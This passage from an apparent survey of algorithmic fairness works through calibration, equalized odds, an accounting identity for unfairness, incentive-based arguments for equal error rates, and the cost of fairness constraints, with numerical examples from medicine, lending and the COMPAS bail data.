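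The original treatment recommendation had an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% in both groups. Replacing "treat" with a score of 82% in A and 53% in B, and "don't treat" with 11% in A and 3% in B, gives calibrated scores. A doctor who applies the threshold of 20% to everyone will then make exactly the recommended decisions, which satisfy equalized odds. The generalised error rates of the scores still differ between the groups, as the impossibility theorem requires. The generalised FPR is 0.25 in A and 0.13 in B, and the generalised FNR is 0.25 in A and 0.52 in B.

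For equal error rates, the two conditions become limits on the rates themselves. The group with the lower base rate, L, determines how reliable a positive decision must be, and the group with the higher one, H, does the same for a negative decision:

(1 − FNR)/FPR ≥ [p*/(1 − p*)]·[(1 − π_L)/π_L]

(1 − FPR)/FNR > [(1 − p*)/p*]·[π_H/(1 − π_H)]

In the treatment example, the right-hand sides are 1 and 4, and the recommendation passes because its ratios are 4.5 and 8. If its FNR rose to 30%, the second ratio would fall to 2.7, which is below 4, and no calibrated score could lead a cost-minimising doctor to those decisions. The data must also be good enough to achieve the chosen error rates in both groups, so more informative data make a solution easier to find.

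Many different calibrated scores can lead to the same decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar first find the feasible error rates with the lowest cost to the user, then use a linear program to find the most accurate scores that produce those rates. On the COMPAS data, where Pleiss and colleagues had found no solution, their method removed the racial gaps in error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 and kept the scores calibrated.

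They also simulated a lender with survey data on whether people could pay their housing and utility bills. The lender required a score of about 0.9, and the aim was equal opportunity between people with more and less education:

| | Creditworthy, more education: share with a loan | Creditworthy, less education: share with a loan | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.517 |
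| Calibrated scores with equal opportunity | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.532 |
| Most accurate scores without sensitive data | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.591 |

Equal opportunity raised the lender's loss by about 3%, and requiring calibration as well did not raise it further. Leaving out sensitive data, a common approach to fairness, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

This answers the claim that calibrated scores make unequal error rates inevitable, but the method has drawbacks. It still has to withhold information, which it does by randomising some scores. Predictive values also remain unequal between the groups. The result depends on knowing the user's threshold. A doctor who treated only patients with at least a 60% chance of illness would treat nobody in group B, because the highest score there is 53%. Reich and Vijaykumar can allow for a range of thresholds, but a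 wider range leaves fewer solutions.

The same separation works for other constraints, including equal expected error cost. The clinic's calibrated scores and single threshold already satisfy that constraint for A and B without anyone withholding information.

### An accounting identity for unfairness

The impossibility theorem says that some criterion must fail, but not by how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the total. They assume only that a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, so it may be too high for one group and too low for another. Their identity is then

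imbalance + miscalibration = MSE·[P(group A | Y = 1) − P(group A | Y = 0)]

where MSE is the mean squared error. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' average scores among ill people and among healthy people. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the shares who are ill among people with the same score. Both compare A with B, and the weights are largest where there are many people and a good mix of both groups. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

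Without imbalance or miscalibration, the right-hand side must be zero, so either prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. This is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues again.

For yes-or-no decisions, let PPV and FOR be the shares of ill people among those with D = 1 and D = 0 in the whole population. Writing Δ for A's value minus B's, the left-hand side of the identity becomes

w₁·ΔPPV + w₀·ΔFOR + (PPV − FOR)·(u₀·ΔFPR − u₁·ΔFNR)

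Each weight is the share of the population with that decision (for w) or true state (for u), multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the proportion of those people who belong to A. The MSE is the error from using PPV and FOR as everyone's score.

For the original treatment recommendation, the MSE is 0.125. Group A contains 71% of all ill people and 38% of all healthy ones, so the budget is 0.125 × 0.33 = 0.041. Since the error rates are equal, all of it must come from unequal predictive values. The 29-point gap among people told "treat" accounts for 0.030, and the 8-point gap among those told "don't treat" accounts for 0.011. A method that equalized the predictive values without changing the MSE would have to make the error rates unequal.

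Elzayn and Goldin checked the identity on COMPAS and three other datasets. As they gave models more information, the error and the total violation shrank together. Existing methods for improving fairness mostly replaced one kind of violation with another, and often increased the total by reducing accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

That conclusion is too broad if fairness concerns the cost of errors. The gaps in FPR and FNR enter the identity with opposite signs, so a group that does worse on both can appear to be treated fairly. Groups B and C have the same base rate, so their budget is zero, but the clinic's scores have a higher generalised FPR and FNR in C, and the two gaps cancel exactly. Elzayn and Goldin point out that such offsets follow from arithmetic rather than from a moral judgment.

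Better predictions can also lower the budget while making the groups' expected costs less equal. If the clinic's scores became perfect for B and stayed the same for A, the budget would fall from 0.054 to 0.035, but the gap in generalised expected error cost would rise from 0.45 to 1.05. Greater accuracy narrows the gap only if accuracy improves enough for the worse-served group.

The conflict also arises partly because people are divided into ill and healthy. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which the outcome can take any value between 0 and 1, like the severity of an illness. The score indicates only whether severity is above or below one half, and the chance of belonging to each group depends only on that same fact. Within each half, the two groups therefore have the same scores and the same average severity. The score is calibrated for both groups and balanced at every level of severity,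 although it is imperfect and one group is more severely ill on average.

### A lower bound on error under equal error rates

The title theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola's paper shows that if two groups' data differ in distribution, the groups can match on every average in a finite list but will still differ on some other average. The theorem is sound, but by itself it has little bearing on fairness, because the remaining difference may not matter to anybody. A planner who has chosen a payoff matrix and a way of comparing groups doesn't need every average to match.

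Another result in the paper bears more directly on error rates. Suppose that decisions satisfy equalized odds and that base rates differ. The share of a group that receives D = 1 is FPR + π·(1 − FNR − FPR), so the difference between the groups' shares is

Δ = |π_A − π_B|·|1 − FNR − FPR|

If the groups receive D = 1 at similar rates, the decisions can therefore contain little information about who is ill. This leads to a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions:

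error ≥ min(p, 1 − p)·(1 − Δ/|π_A − π_B|)

where p is the base rate of the whole population.

The treatment recommendation reaches 55% of A and 34% of B, so Δ is 0.21, while the base rates differ by 0.30 and p is 0.35. At least 0.35 × (1 − 0.21/0.30) = 10.5% of decisions must therefore be wrong. In fact 16.5% are wrong, because the recommendation treats some healthy people and misses some ill ones. A recommendation that never treated a healthy person and missed 30% of the ill would have the same Δ and reach the bound exactly.

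Equalized odds alone does not force any errors, since perfect decisions satisfy it. The bound gives the minimum error rate when the groups must also receive treatment at similar rates. If Δ had to be at most 0.06, at least 28% of decisions would be wrong. If Δ had to be zero, the minimum would be 35%, the same error rate as treating nobody.

The bound counts every error equally, but the same argument works with costs. The average loss per person is at least

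min(p·c_FN, (1 − p)·c_FP)·(1 − Δ/|π_A − π_B|)

With costs of 4 and 1, this is 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 for the treatment recommendation, compared with an actual loss of 0.27. The decisions with the lowest expected cost for this Δ now treat everyone who is ill and 30% of healthy people. Compared with missing 30% of the ill, this raises the share of wrong decisions from 10.5% to 19.5% but reduces the expected cost by more than half.

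## Equal error rates derived from incentives

The derivations from payoffs take people's true states as given and determine how to distribute the losses from errors. That makes sense for illness, which people don't choose, but they do choose whether to pay their taxes or commit a crime, and their choice may depend on the decision rule. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) models a court that wants to minimize crime and has no interest in fairness. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, such a court will give every group the same error rates.

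### How errors affect the choice to commit a crime

Let Y = 1 if a person commits a crime and D = 1 if the court finds them guilty. Crime brings a gain of ρ. Staying honest brings ω, the value of the person's outside option, such as the wage from a legal job. A guilty verdict costs κ, whether or not the person did it. The court convicts a criminal with probability TPR (the true positive rate, 1 − FNR) and an innocent person with probability FPR, so the expected utilities are

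crime: ρ − κ·TPR

no crime: ω − κ·FPR

The person commits the crime if

ρ − ω ≥ κ·(TPR − FPR)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty that crime adds. With κ = 10, a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 15%, it is 5.5, which deters everyone whose net gain from crime is smaller. Wrongful convictions weaken deterrence as much as wrongful acquittals do, because people who risk punishment anyway have less to lose by offending. Either raising the FPR to 30% or lowering the TPR to 55% would reduce the added penalty to 4.

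Only the person knows their own ρ, κ and ω. The groups differ in how these values are distributed, for instance because members of one group have fewer legal jobs to choose from. The share of group g that offends is H_g(TPR − FPR), where H_g never rises as deterrence grows. This share is the group's base rate π, which now depends on the court's rule.

### Why the same evidence convicts in every group

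Suppose that evidence s occurs with probability f_c(s) for a criminal and f_i(s) for an innocent person, in every group. If the court convicts on evidence s with probability β(s), then

TPR − FPR = Σ (f_c(s) − f_i(s))·β(s)

where the sum runs over all possible evidence. (For continuous evidence, it is an integral.) The sum is largest if the court convicts whenever f_c(s) is at least f_i(s), meaning that the evidence is at least as likely to come from a criminal as from an innocent person. H_g does not appear in this condition. It determines how much crime remains in a group, but not which rule minimises it. The court therefore uses the same evidence threshold for everyone, and both error rates are equal across groups.

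The same evidence does not imply the same probability of guilt, which is

P(Y = 1 | s, g) = π_g·f_c(s) / [π_g·f_c(s) + (1 − π_g)·f_i(s)]

When the evidence is continuous, f_c and f_i are equal at the threshold, and the formula reduces to π_g. The court therefore convicts people when the evidence makes them more likely to be guilty than the average member of their group. The best rule for fixed base rates, a single threshold on the probability of guilt, would give the same verdicts only if the groups had equal crime rates.

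Jung and colleagues explain that a group's crime rate gives information about guilt but is beyond any individual's control. A court that uses this rate makes punishment depend less on what a person does.

Consider a case with two groups of 1,000 people. In A, 400 members are tempted by crime, compared with 100 in B. The net gains of the tempted members range evenly from 0 to 10, and nobody else would ever offend. The penalty is 10 for everybody. The court sees one of four levels of evidence about each person:

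| Evidence | Probability if innocent | Probability if guilty | Chance of guilt in A | Chance of guilt in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Weak | 25% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| Moderate | 10% | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Strong | 5% | 40% | 64% | 27% |

Convicting on moderate or strong evidence gives a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 15%, a difference of 55 points. Convicting only on strong evidence would reduce the difference to 35 points, and convicting on weak evidence as well would reduce it to 50. The moderate threshold therefore deters best in both groups. It leaves 45% of the tempted members undeterred, which means 180 crimes in A and 45 in B. The last two columns of the table use these crime rates.

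The court convicts a member of B who has a 12% chance of being guilty and acquits a member of A who has a 15% chance. Predictive parity fails badly, since 51% of the people convicted in A are guilty, compared with only 18% of those convicted in B.

### What the court is trying to achieve

No real court would knowingly convict people who are 88% likely to be innocent. This one does so because wrongful convictions matter to it only if they weaken deterrence. Compare its rule with one that convicts anybody whose chance of guilt exceeds 30%, taking into account how people respond:

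| | Moderate evidence: A | Moderate evidence: B | Chance of guilt over 30%: A | Chance of guilt over 30%: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed to convict | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| False positive rate | 15% | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Crimes | 180 | 45 | 180 | 65 |
| Innocent people convicted | 123 | 143 | 123 | 47 |

The single threshold on the chance of guilt allows 20 more crimes in B but spares almost 100 innocent people from conviction. If the court counted each wrongful conviction as half as bad as a crime, it would minimise total harm by requiring strong evidence in B and moderate evidence in A. Its error rates would then be unequal even though the evidence is equally good in both groups. The theorem therefore depends on the court aiming only to reduce crime, which is a serious limitation in criminal justice.

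A decision-maker with other aims can do best with a rule that discourages compliance. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, treat the crime-minimising court as a special case of a decision-maker who may also care about accuracy. In one example, D = 1 is a reward, Y = 1 means complying with a standard, and 16% of people would comply without any incentive. Rewarding people with good signals raises compliance to 91%, and at best 85% of decisions are then correct. Rewarding only people with very bad signals lowers compliance to 7%, but 87% of decisions are correct because hardly anybody complies or gets the reward. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, had already found that such a perverse rule can be the most accurate.

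A decision-maker who maximises accuracy might therefore encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in another. Penn and Patty prove that this cannot happen if the decision-maker prefers people to comply whatever the decision, and does not prefer errors to correct decisions in both true states. A decision-maker who maximises accuracy does not meet the first condition, because refusing someone a reward is correct only if that person did not comply.

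### Which assumptions the result needs

The court must commit to its rule in advance, because once people have acted, its verdicts can no longer deter them, and a judge who wanted accurate verdicts would start using the group's crime rate. People also have to know the rule and respond to it. Jung and colleagues introduce their paper with the COMPAS dispute, but their model fits a criminal trial better than a bail hearing. A verdict is based on evidence of what somebody has done, whereas a risk score is produced before the conduct it predicts, so it cannot depend on whether the person chooses to reoffend.

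The equal weight on the two error rates is another assumption. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two experiments in which participants could steal from each other under different probabilities of judicial error. Both types of error weakened deterrence, but wrongful convictions weakened it more. In an earlier version of the paper, they show that risk aversion, loss aversion or a particular dislike of unfair procedures could explain such a difference, but they attribute the difference in the later experiments entirely to the expected gains from crime.

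This need not undermine equal error rates. If a wrongful conviction weakens deterrence w times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the court should convict when f_c(s) ≥ w·f_i(s). As long as w is the same for everyone, the court still applies one rule to all groups. With w = 4, the court in the example would require strong evidence to convict members of either group.

Finally, the evidence must depend on a person's conduct and not on their group, and the court must see it equally often in each group. Jung and colleagues admit that neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and they examine what happens when each fails.

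### When policing or evidence differs between groups

Suppose the police inspect a share θ_g of group g, and the court can convict only people they have inspected. Committing a crime then raises a person's expected penalty by θ_g·κ·(TPR − FPR), where both rates are measured among inspected people. The court's best rule still maximises TPR − FPR, so the error rates among inspected people remain equal across groups.

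Innocent people in two groups can face different risks of conviction even when error rates are equal among those the police inspect. If the police inspect 40% of group A and 20% of group B, and 15% of inspected innocents are convicted in each group, an innocent person's overall risk of conviction is 6% in A and 3% in B. Most datasets would not show this difference because they include only people whom the police have inspected.

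Jung and colleagues assume that each police officer wants as many successful inspections as possible. Officers therefore concentrate on the group with more crime until the groups' crime rates are equal, provided they do not ignore either group completely. Given the court's rule, these choices maximise total crime if the groups' crime curves have the same shape and each additional unit of deterrence prevents more crime than the last.

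Differences in evidence are a bigger problem for the theorem. The court still maximises TPR − FPR in each group, but the error rates that achieve this may differ between groups. For example, the best rule might have a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 15% in one group, and a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 30% in the other. Deterrence is the same in both, but innocent people in the second group are twice as likely to be convicted.

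If the evidence is better in one group, deterrence will also be unequal. Suppose evidence is a normally distributed number that is higher for criminals by one standard deviation in A and by two in B. Deterrence, the difference between TPR and FPR, can then reach at most 38 points in A and 68 in B. Equalising it would mean lowering B to 38. Equalising only the false positive rates, at 31%, would leave A at 38 and B at 62. Crime is lowest when neither deterrence nor error rates are constrained to be equal. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions that includes this one, equalising either error rate on its own leads to less crime than equalising deterrence.

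They suggest using unequal error rates as a diagnostic. If people respond rationally to the rule, a gap means either that the rule does not minimise crime or that something earlier in the process, such as policing or the quality of evidence, differs between groups. In the second case, they recommend fixing the earlier problem before constraining the court. A regulator who knows the true outcomes can calculate error rates without identifying people at the margin, which a test for a single threshold would require. But a gap could also mean that the court cares about wrongful convictions, and the diagnostic cannot distinguish this from a mistake.

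### Nobody would rather belong to the other group

Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, derive equal error rates without assuming that the decision-maker wants to influence behaviour. They call a rule envy-free if nobody, before acting, would rather belong to another group. Each person makes this comparison knowing their own type, which includes any personal characteristic that affects their payoffs, such as how tempted they are by crime. Preferences must be group-independent, meaning that two people of the same type value every combination of conduct and decision equally, whatever their groups.

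For yes-or-no decisions and conduct, envy-freeness is equivalent to equalized odds. Someone who would always stay honest cares only about the risk of a wrongful conviction, so they envy the group with the lower false positive rate (FPR). Someone who would always offend envies the group with the lower true positive rate (TPR). If nobody envies anybody, both rates must therefore be equal across groups. Conversely, if both rates are equal across groups, changing groups would make no difference to anyone.

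Envy-freeness also implies that two people of the same type would choose the same conduct even if they belonged to different groups. Patty and Penn call this equal opportunity, but it differs from Hardt and colleagues' criterion of equal true positive rates. Patty and Penn's condition is weaker than envy-freeness. In the earlier example with equal deterrence, people of the same type make the same choices in both groups, but everyone in the second group faces a conviction risk 15 points higher and would prefer to be in the first.

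Unlike the derivation from a crime-minimising court, this one has a fairness premise. The premise is easier to apply than equal average utility, because people compare two positions by their own preferences and nobody has to measure one person's loss against another's. But the derivation assumes that preferences do not differ between groups. If day labourers lose more than office workers from the same error, equal error rates may leave a labourer envious. The equivalence also fails with three or more possible decisions. For example, a court that can acquit, fine or imprison might give two groups different mixes of fines and prison that are equally bad for the people concerned.

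Patty and Penn give predictive parity a similar basis. They call a rule prejudice-free if nobody, after receiving their decision, would rather belong to another group. Suppose a favourable decision is valuable because of what others infer from it. If an employer trusts a certificate less when a member of B holds it, certificate holders in B would rather belong to A. The two kinds of freedom from envy generally conflict when base rates differ, for the same reason that equalized odds and predictive parity do.

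### Making both criteria hold by changing the stakes

If behaviour responds to incentives, a policymaker can try to remove the conflict between the usual fairness criteria by making the base rates equal. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) proposes doing this over the long term. Its main example is an employer whose hiring policy affects how much workers invest in their skills. By choosing the policy with this response in mind, the employer can steer two groups towards equal productivity.

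Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume instead that the groups' underlying disadvantages persist. They let the policymaker change the stakes, r, which are the difference in value between a favourable and an unfavourable decision. Let D = 1 be the favourable decision and Y = 1 compliance with a rule, which costs a person c. Someone in group g complies if

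c ≤ r_g·(TPR_g − FPR_g)

In their solution, the policymaker first equalises the error rates, making some decisions at random if necessary. Because these rates do not depend on how many people comply, the policymaker can then adjust r_g until compliance is equal too. As a result, each combination of decision and true state makes up the same share of both groups, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible without discouraging compliance in either group, provided that the stakes may differ between groups.

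Whether they have to differ depends on the costs of compliance. Suppose that TPR is 75% and FPR is 25%, so that TPR − FPR is 0.5. With this value, three examples from the paper work out as follows:

| Costs in A (mean, standard deviation) | Costs in B (mean, standard deviation) | Compliance without incentives | Stakes that equalise compliance | Resulting compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | A 50%, B 16% | A 0, B 2 | 50% |
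| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | A 50%, B 16% | 4 for both | 84% |
| 0, 2 | −1, 1 | A 50%, B 84% | −4 for both | 16% |

In the top row, the share of people with costs below any given level is smaller in B than in A, which means that B's cost distribution stochastically dominates A's. The same incentive therefore always produces less compliance in B, so equal stakes cannot equalize compliance. With stakes of 2 for both groups, 84% of A and 50% of B would comply, and the predictive values would be 94% and 75%. Stakes of 2 for A and 4 for B would also give equal compliance, at 84%, so the stakes in A need not be zero.

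In the middle row, the two distributions cross at a cost of 2, so the same share of each group has costs below 2. Equal stakes of 4 make exactly these people comply. In the bottom row, the distributions cross at −2. Equal stakes then produce equal compliance only if the "favourable" decision is a penalty, which discourages many people who would have complied anyway. Equalized odds, predictive parity, equal stakes and an incentive that does not discourage compliance can therefore all hold together only if the distributions cross at a cost of zero or more.

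Penn and Patty point out that slightly different cost distributions would usually still cross, so the compatible cases are not coincidences. But the policymaker has to set the stakes to match the crossing point, and people's costs are private. With equal stakes of 2 instead of 4, compliance in the middle row would be 69% in A and 50% in B.

The model also does not distinguish between higher stakes that come from a larger reward and those that come from a harsher punishment, but the difference matters. In the earlier crime example, A has more tempted members, perhaps because it has fewer legal jobs. To lower A's crime rate to B's 4.5% with the same evidence threshold, the court would have to raise the penalty for A from 10 to about 16. The groups would then have equal error rates and equal predictive values, the criteria that envy-freeness and prejudice-freeness are meant to justify. But members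 of A would still have good reason to envy B, because an innocent member of A would face an expected penalty of 2.4, compared with 1.5 in B.

Unequal policing can have the same effect. When the officers equalised crime rates by inspecting one group more often, they raised that group's stakes, because the expected penalty depends on θ_g·κ.

Penn and Patty do not recommend unequal stakes. They note that means-tested benefits and fines that rise with income already attach different consequences to the same decision, and they connect equal stakes to the American law on disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a formally neutral rule needs a justification if it has unequal effects. By that standard, equal stakes need a justification whenever they lead to unequal compliance. Penn and Patty's model doesn't apply to past criminal records or medical diagnoses,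 which cannot respond to incentives, so it cannot resolve the conflict in the treatment example.

### Incentives compared with welfare

An argument from welfare requires base rates, the payoffs of decision subjects and a premise about whose average payoffs should be equal. These can be used to calculate which group is worse served and by how much. The argument from a crime-minimising court requires a theory of how people respond to incentives and an assumption about evidence, but no fairness premise and no estimate of c_FN or c_FP. It can justify equal error rates to someone who cares only about crime. But in this argument, convicting an innocent person matters only because it weakens deterrence, so that person has no claim against the court.

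The two approaches can disagree even when the payoffs are the same. A planner who compares whole groups will want statistical parity, as in the case where detention harms every defendant equally, but the court in the example convicts 249 people in A and 175 in B. A planner who compares only people with the same true state will approve of the court's rule.

That agreement ends if the evidence improves in only one group. Suppose a new forensic test identifies offenders in B without error but doesn't work in A. The crime-minimising court would stop convicting innocent people in B but still convict 15% of innocent people in A. Jung and colleagues' argument gives no reason to object, since making deliberate mistakes about B would only cause more crime. A planner who thinks that innocent people have equal claims would have a reason to object and could ask the court to develop a better test for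 A.

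## Maximising the decision-maker's utility under the constraint

A fairness constraint excludes some decision rules but leaves the choice among the rest to the decision-maker. A hospital or bank, for example, will pick the permitted rule that best serves its own aims, and that choice determines how the constraint affects people.

### A multiplier for each group

Let u_dy be the decision-maker's payoff from decision d in state y, and let k_FN = u11 − u01 and k_FP = u00 − u10 be the decision-maker's own costs of the two errors. We assume that both are positive. Giving D = 1 to a person with probability p then changes the two sides' expected payoffs by

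decision-maker's gain: f(p) = p·k_FN − (1 − p)·k_FP

subject's gain: g(p) = p·c_FN − (1 − p)·c_FP

Without a constraint, the decision-maker chooses D = 1 whenever f(p) is positive. Now suppose that groups A and B must have the same expected utility, and let n_A and n_B be their shares of the population. The standard way to maximise something subject to an equation is to add the equation to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

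n_A·E[U | A] + n_B·E[U | B] + λ·(E[V | A] − E[V | B])

Here U is the decision-maker's payoff and V the subject's. The multiplier works like a price on inequality, and the solution is the value of λ at which the best rule satisfies the constraint. Since each group's expected utility is a constant plus the average of D times the gain, the part of the sum that depends on decisions about A is

n_A·E[D·(f(p) + μ_A·g(p)) | A], where μ_A = λ/n_A

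The part for B has the same form, with μ_B = −λ/n_B. Every person adds a separate term, so the best rule gives D = 1 to a member of group a exactly when

f(p) + μ_a·g(p) > 0

The two multipliers have opposite signs, so the decision-maker must count gains to one group's members positively and gains to the other's negatively. The smaller group's multiplier is larger in magnitude because each decision shifts its average more. Constraining expected error costs instead of total utilities gives the same form of rule, since the two differ only by constants.

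Both gains are linear in p, so their weighted sum is too, and it changes sign at most once, at

t_a = (k_FP + μ_a·c_FP) / (k_FN + k_FP + μ_a·(c_FN + c_FP))

The denominator is the slope of the sum. If the slope is positive, people above t_a get D = 1, which is an ordinary threshold that differs between groups. If the slope is negative, people below t_a get D = 1, which is an upper-bound threshold that favours people with a lower probability of Y = 1.

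### A hospital that has to equalise

Wilms and Heitz use payoffs that can produce such a reversal. In medical terms, a hospital gains 1 from treating someone who is ill and loses 0.5 from treating someone who is healthy. A patient who is ill gains 1 from treatment, while a healthy patient loses 1 from its side effects. Not treating has a payoff of zero for everyone. Therefore f(p) = 1.5p − 0.5 and g(p) = 2p − 1, so the hospital wants to treat anyone whose probability of illness is above 1/3, while patients benefit on average only above 1/2.

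Suppose that two new groups of 1,000 people have these probabilities of illness:

| Probability of illness | Members of A | Members of B | Hospital's gain from treating one | Patient's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 0.4 | 800 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 400 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

As λ rises from zero, the hospital closes the gap in steps, starting with the cheapest:

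| Treated in A | Treated in B | Hospital's total utility | Average patient utility in A | Average patient utility in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.6 and 0.9 | 700 | −0.12 | 0.42 |
| Everyone | Everyone | 680 | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Only 0.6 | Everyone | 600 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Only 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.6 | 260 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Only the second step makes any patient better off, because it stops treatment for people in A who can expect to be harmed by it. The first step treats 100 members of B who are probably healthy, and the last step turns away the 400 people most likely to be ill.

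The hospital picks those 400 because they have the most to lose. Turning away a patient at 0.9 lowers the hospital's utility by 0.85 and B's total utility by 0.80, so the hospital loses 1.06 for each unit B loses. Turning away a patient at 0.6 lowers the hospital's utility by 0.40 but B's by only 0.20, so the hospital loses 2 for each unit B loses. In the formula, multipliers of 1.5 for A and −1.5 for B produce the last row. With these multipliers, the hospital treats members of A above 0.44 and members of B below 0.67.

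The hospital gives up 0.33 units of its own utility per unit reduction in the gap in the first step, 0.50 in the second and 1.06 in the third. Zeng and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern for classification error and linear disparity measures. They show that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted disparity, so error rises faster as the permitted disparity shrinks.

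### When the rule reverses

The slope is negative if μ_a·(c_FN + c_FP) < −(k_FN + k_FP). When c_FN + c_FP is positive, as it usually is, this can happen only in a group with a negative multiplier, that is, a group whose utility the decision-maker has to lower.

The upper limit depends on the subjects' own threshold, c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN). At that probability g(p) is zero, so the decision-maker acts as if there were no constraint. The hospital would treat a patient at 0.5, so its upper limit in B must lie above 0.5, and the people it leaves out are those who would benefit most. A bank that is stricter than its borrowers would refuse someone at the borrowers' own threshold, so its upper limit would lie below that threshold, and everyone who got a loan could expect to be worse off for it. The bank would do this only if it had to push a group's utility below what it would be with no loans at all.

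If a doctor's payoffs are the same as the patients', then f = g. Each group is then already as well off as its probabilities allow, so the doctor can equalise the groups only by making the better-off one worse off. Each unit of harm lowers the doctor's utility by one unit, whichever patients bear it.

Three of the standard criteria never lead to a reversal. Each adds a different term to f(p):

| Criterion | Term added to f(p) | Why there is no reversal |
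|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | μ_a | The term is the same at every p, so the slope does not change |
| Equal opportunity | μ_a·p/π_a | The sum is always negative at p = 0, so with a negative slope nobody gets D = 1 |
| Equal false positive rates | μ_a·(1 − p)/(1 − π_a) | The sum is always positive at p = 1, so with a negative slope everybody gets D = 1 |

Statistical parity corresponds to payoffs with c_FN + c_FP = 0. More generally, Wilms and Heitz show that upper-bound rules can be optimal for whole groups only if the subjects' own threshold lies between 0 and 1, meaning that they want the decision at some probabilities and not at others.

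Equalized odds does not fit this scheme because it consists of two equations. As a group's threshold moves, its two error rates trace out a curve. If predictions are more informative for one group, the two groups' curves may meet only where everybody or nobody gets D = 1. To do better, the decision-maker has to depart from a simple threshold for the better-predicted group, for example by making some of that group's decisions at random until its error rates are as bad as the other group's.

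### What the constraints cost in Broward County

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues used a separate threshold for each group to satisfy their fairness criteria. In 2017, Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that such thresholds maximise the decision-maker's utility under either statistical parity or equal false positive rates.

The proof for false positive rates exchanges one set of defendants for another. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 10% risk of violent crime and releases 18 with a 50% risk. Each group includes nine people who would not offend. Detaining the 18 instead of the ten therefore leaves the false positive rate unchanged but prevents nine crimes instead of one. A court can repeat such exchanges until it detains everyone above some level of risk and no one below it. The argument also holds for constraints that allow a small difference in false positive rates.

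They then estimated what the constraints would cost, using the 3,377 Broward County defendants for whom a single threshold had produced such unequal detention rates. For each constraint they found the thresholds that kept the share detained at 30% and prevented the most violent crime. They chose the thresholds on 70% of the data, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits:

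| Constraint | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the court detained 30% of all 3,377 defendants, the 17% would be about 170 people, and the court would release an equal number of riskier defendants in their place. These harms are real, but they are measured relative to the crime that a single threshold would already allow, and "crime" here means a new arrest for a violent offence. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the figures overstate how much violence the constraints would add.

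These results assume that the decision-maker knows each person's group. Menon and Williamson also consider cases where it is unknown. They subtract a multiple of a fairness measure from the usual expected loss from errors, and show that the multiple can be negative because it is the difference between two Lagrange multipliers, one for each direction of unfairness. The best rule still compares p with a threshold, but the threshold varies from person to person. Under statistical parity, for example, the adjustment for someone with a 70% chance of belonging to A is 0.7·μ_A + 0.3·μ_B. The loss in utility from imposing fairness therefore depends on how closely the features that predict Y also predict group membership.

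### Predictive parity can exclude the best candidates

*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann et al., 2022) solves the problem for predictive parity and shows that the solution can include upper-bound thresholds. Suppose a bank needs a share q of its borrowers in each group to repay. A loan is then worth q·k_FN − (1 − q)·k_FP to the bank on average, whichever applicants it accepts. If that value is positive, the bank wants to make as many loans as it can while keeping the average repayment probability at q.

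When q is above a group's base rate, the bank lends to the safest applicants first, then to riskier ones until the borrowers' average repayment probability falls to q. When q is below the base rate, lending to everyone would make that average too high. The bank can then make the most loans by starting with the riskiest applicants and adding safer ones until the average rises to q, which excludes the safest applicants.

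In the simulations, the bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, so it would normally lend to anyone with more than a 30% chance of repaying. The base rate is 39% in the first group and 60% in the second. If the groups are equally large, predictive parity raises the threshold for the first group to 44% and lowers it for the second to 8%, so the group with fewer creditworthy members faces the stricter standard. If the second group is only a tenth as large as the first, the bank loses little money by distorting decisions about it. The bank then chooses q = 56% and lends to everybody in the small group except those with more than an 84% chance of repaying.

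There was no such reversal in ProPublica's COMPAS data, but the results were about as bad for the disadvantaged group. With payoffs that make releasing a reoffender much worse than detaining someone who wouldn't reoffend, an unconstrained court would detain everyone above a 15% risk. Predictive parity raises the threshold to 27% for white defendants and lowers it to 5% for all others, so the court would detain almost all non-white defendants.

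Baumann and colleagues prove that if false omission rates must also be equal, then in every group but one the best rule must pass over some people in favour of others with a lower p.

### The whole frontier

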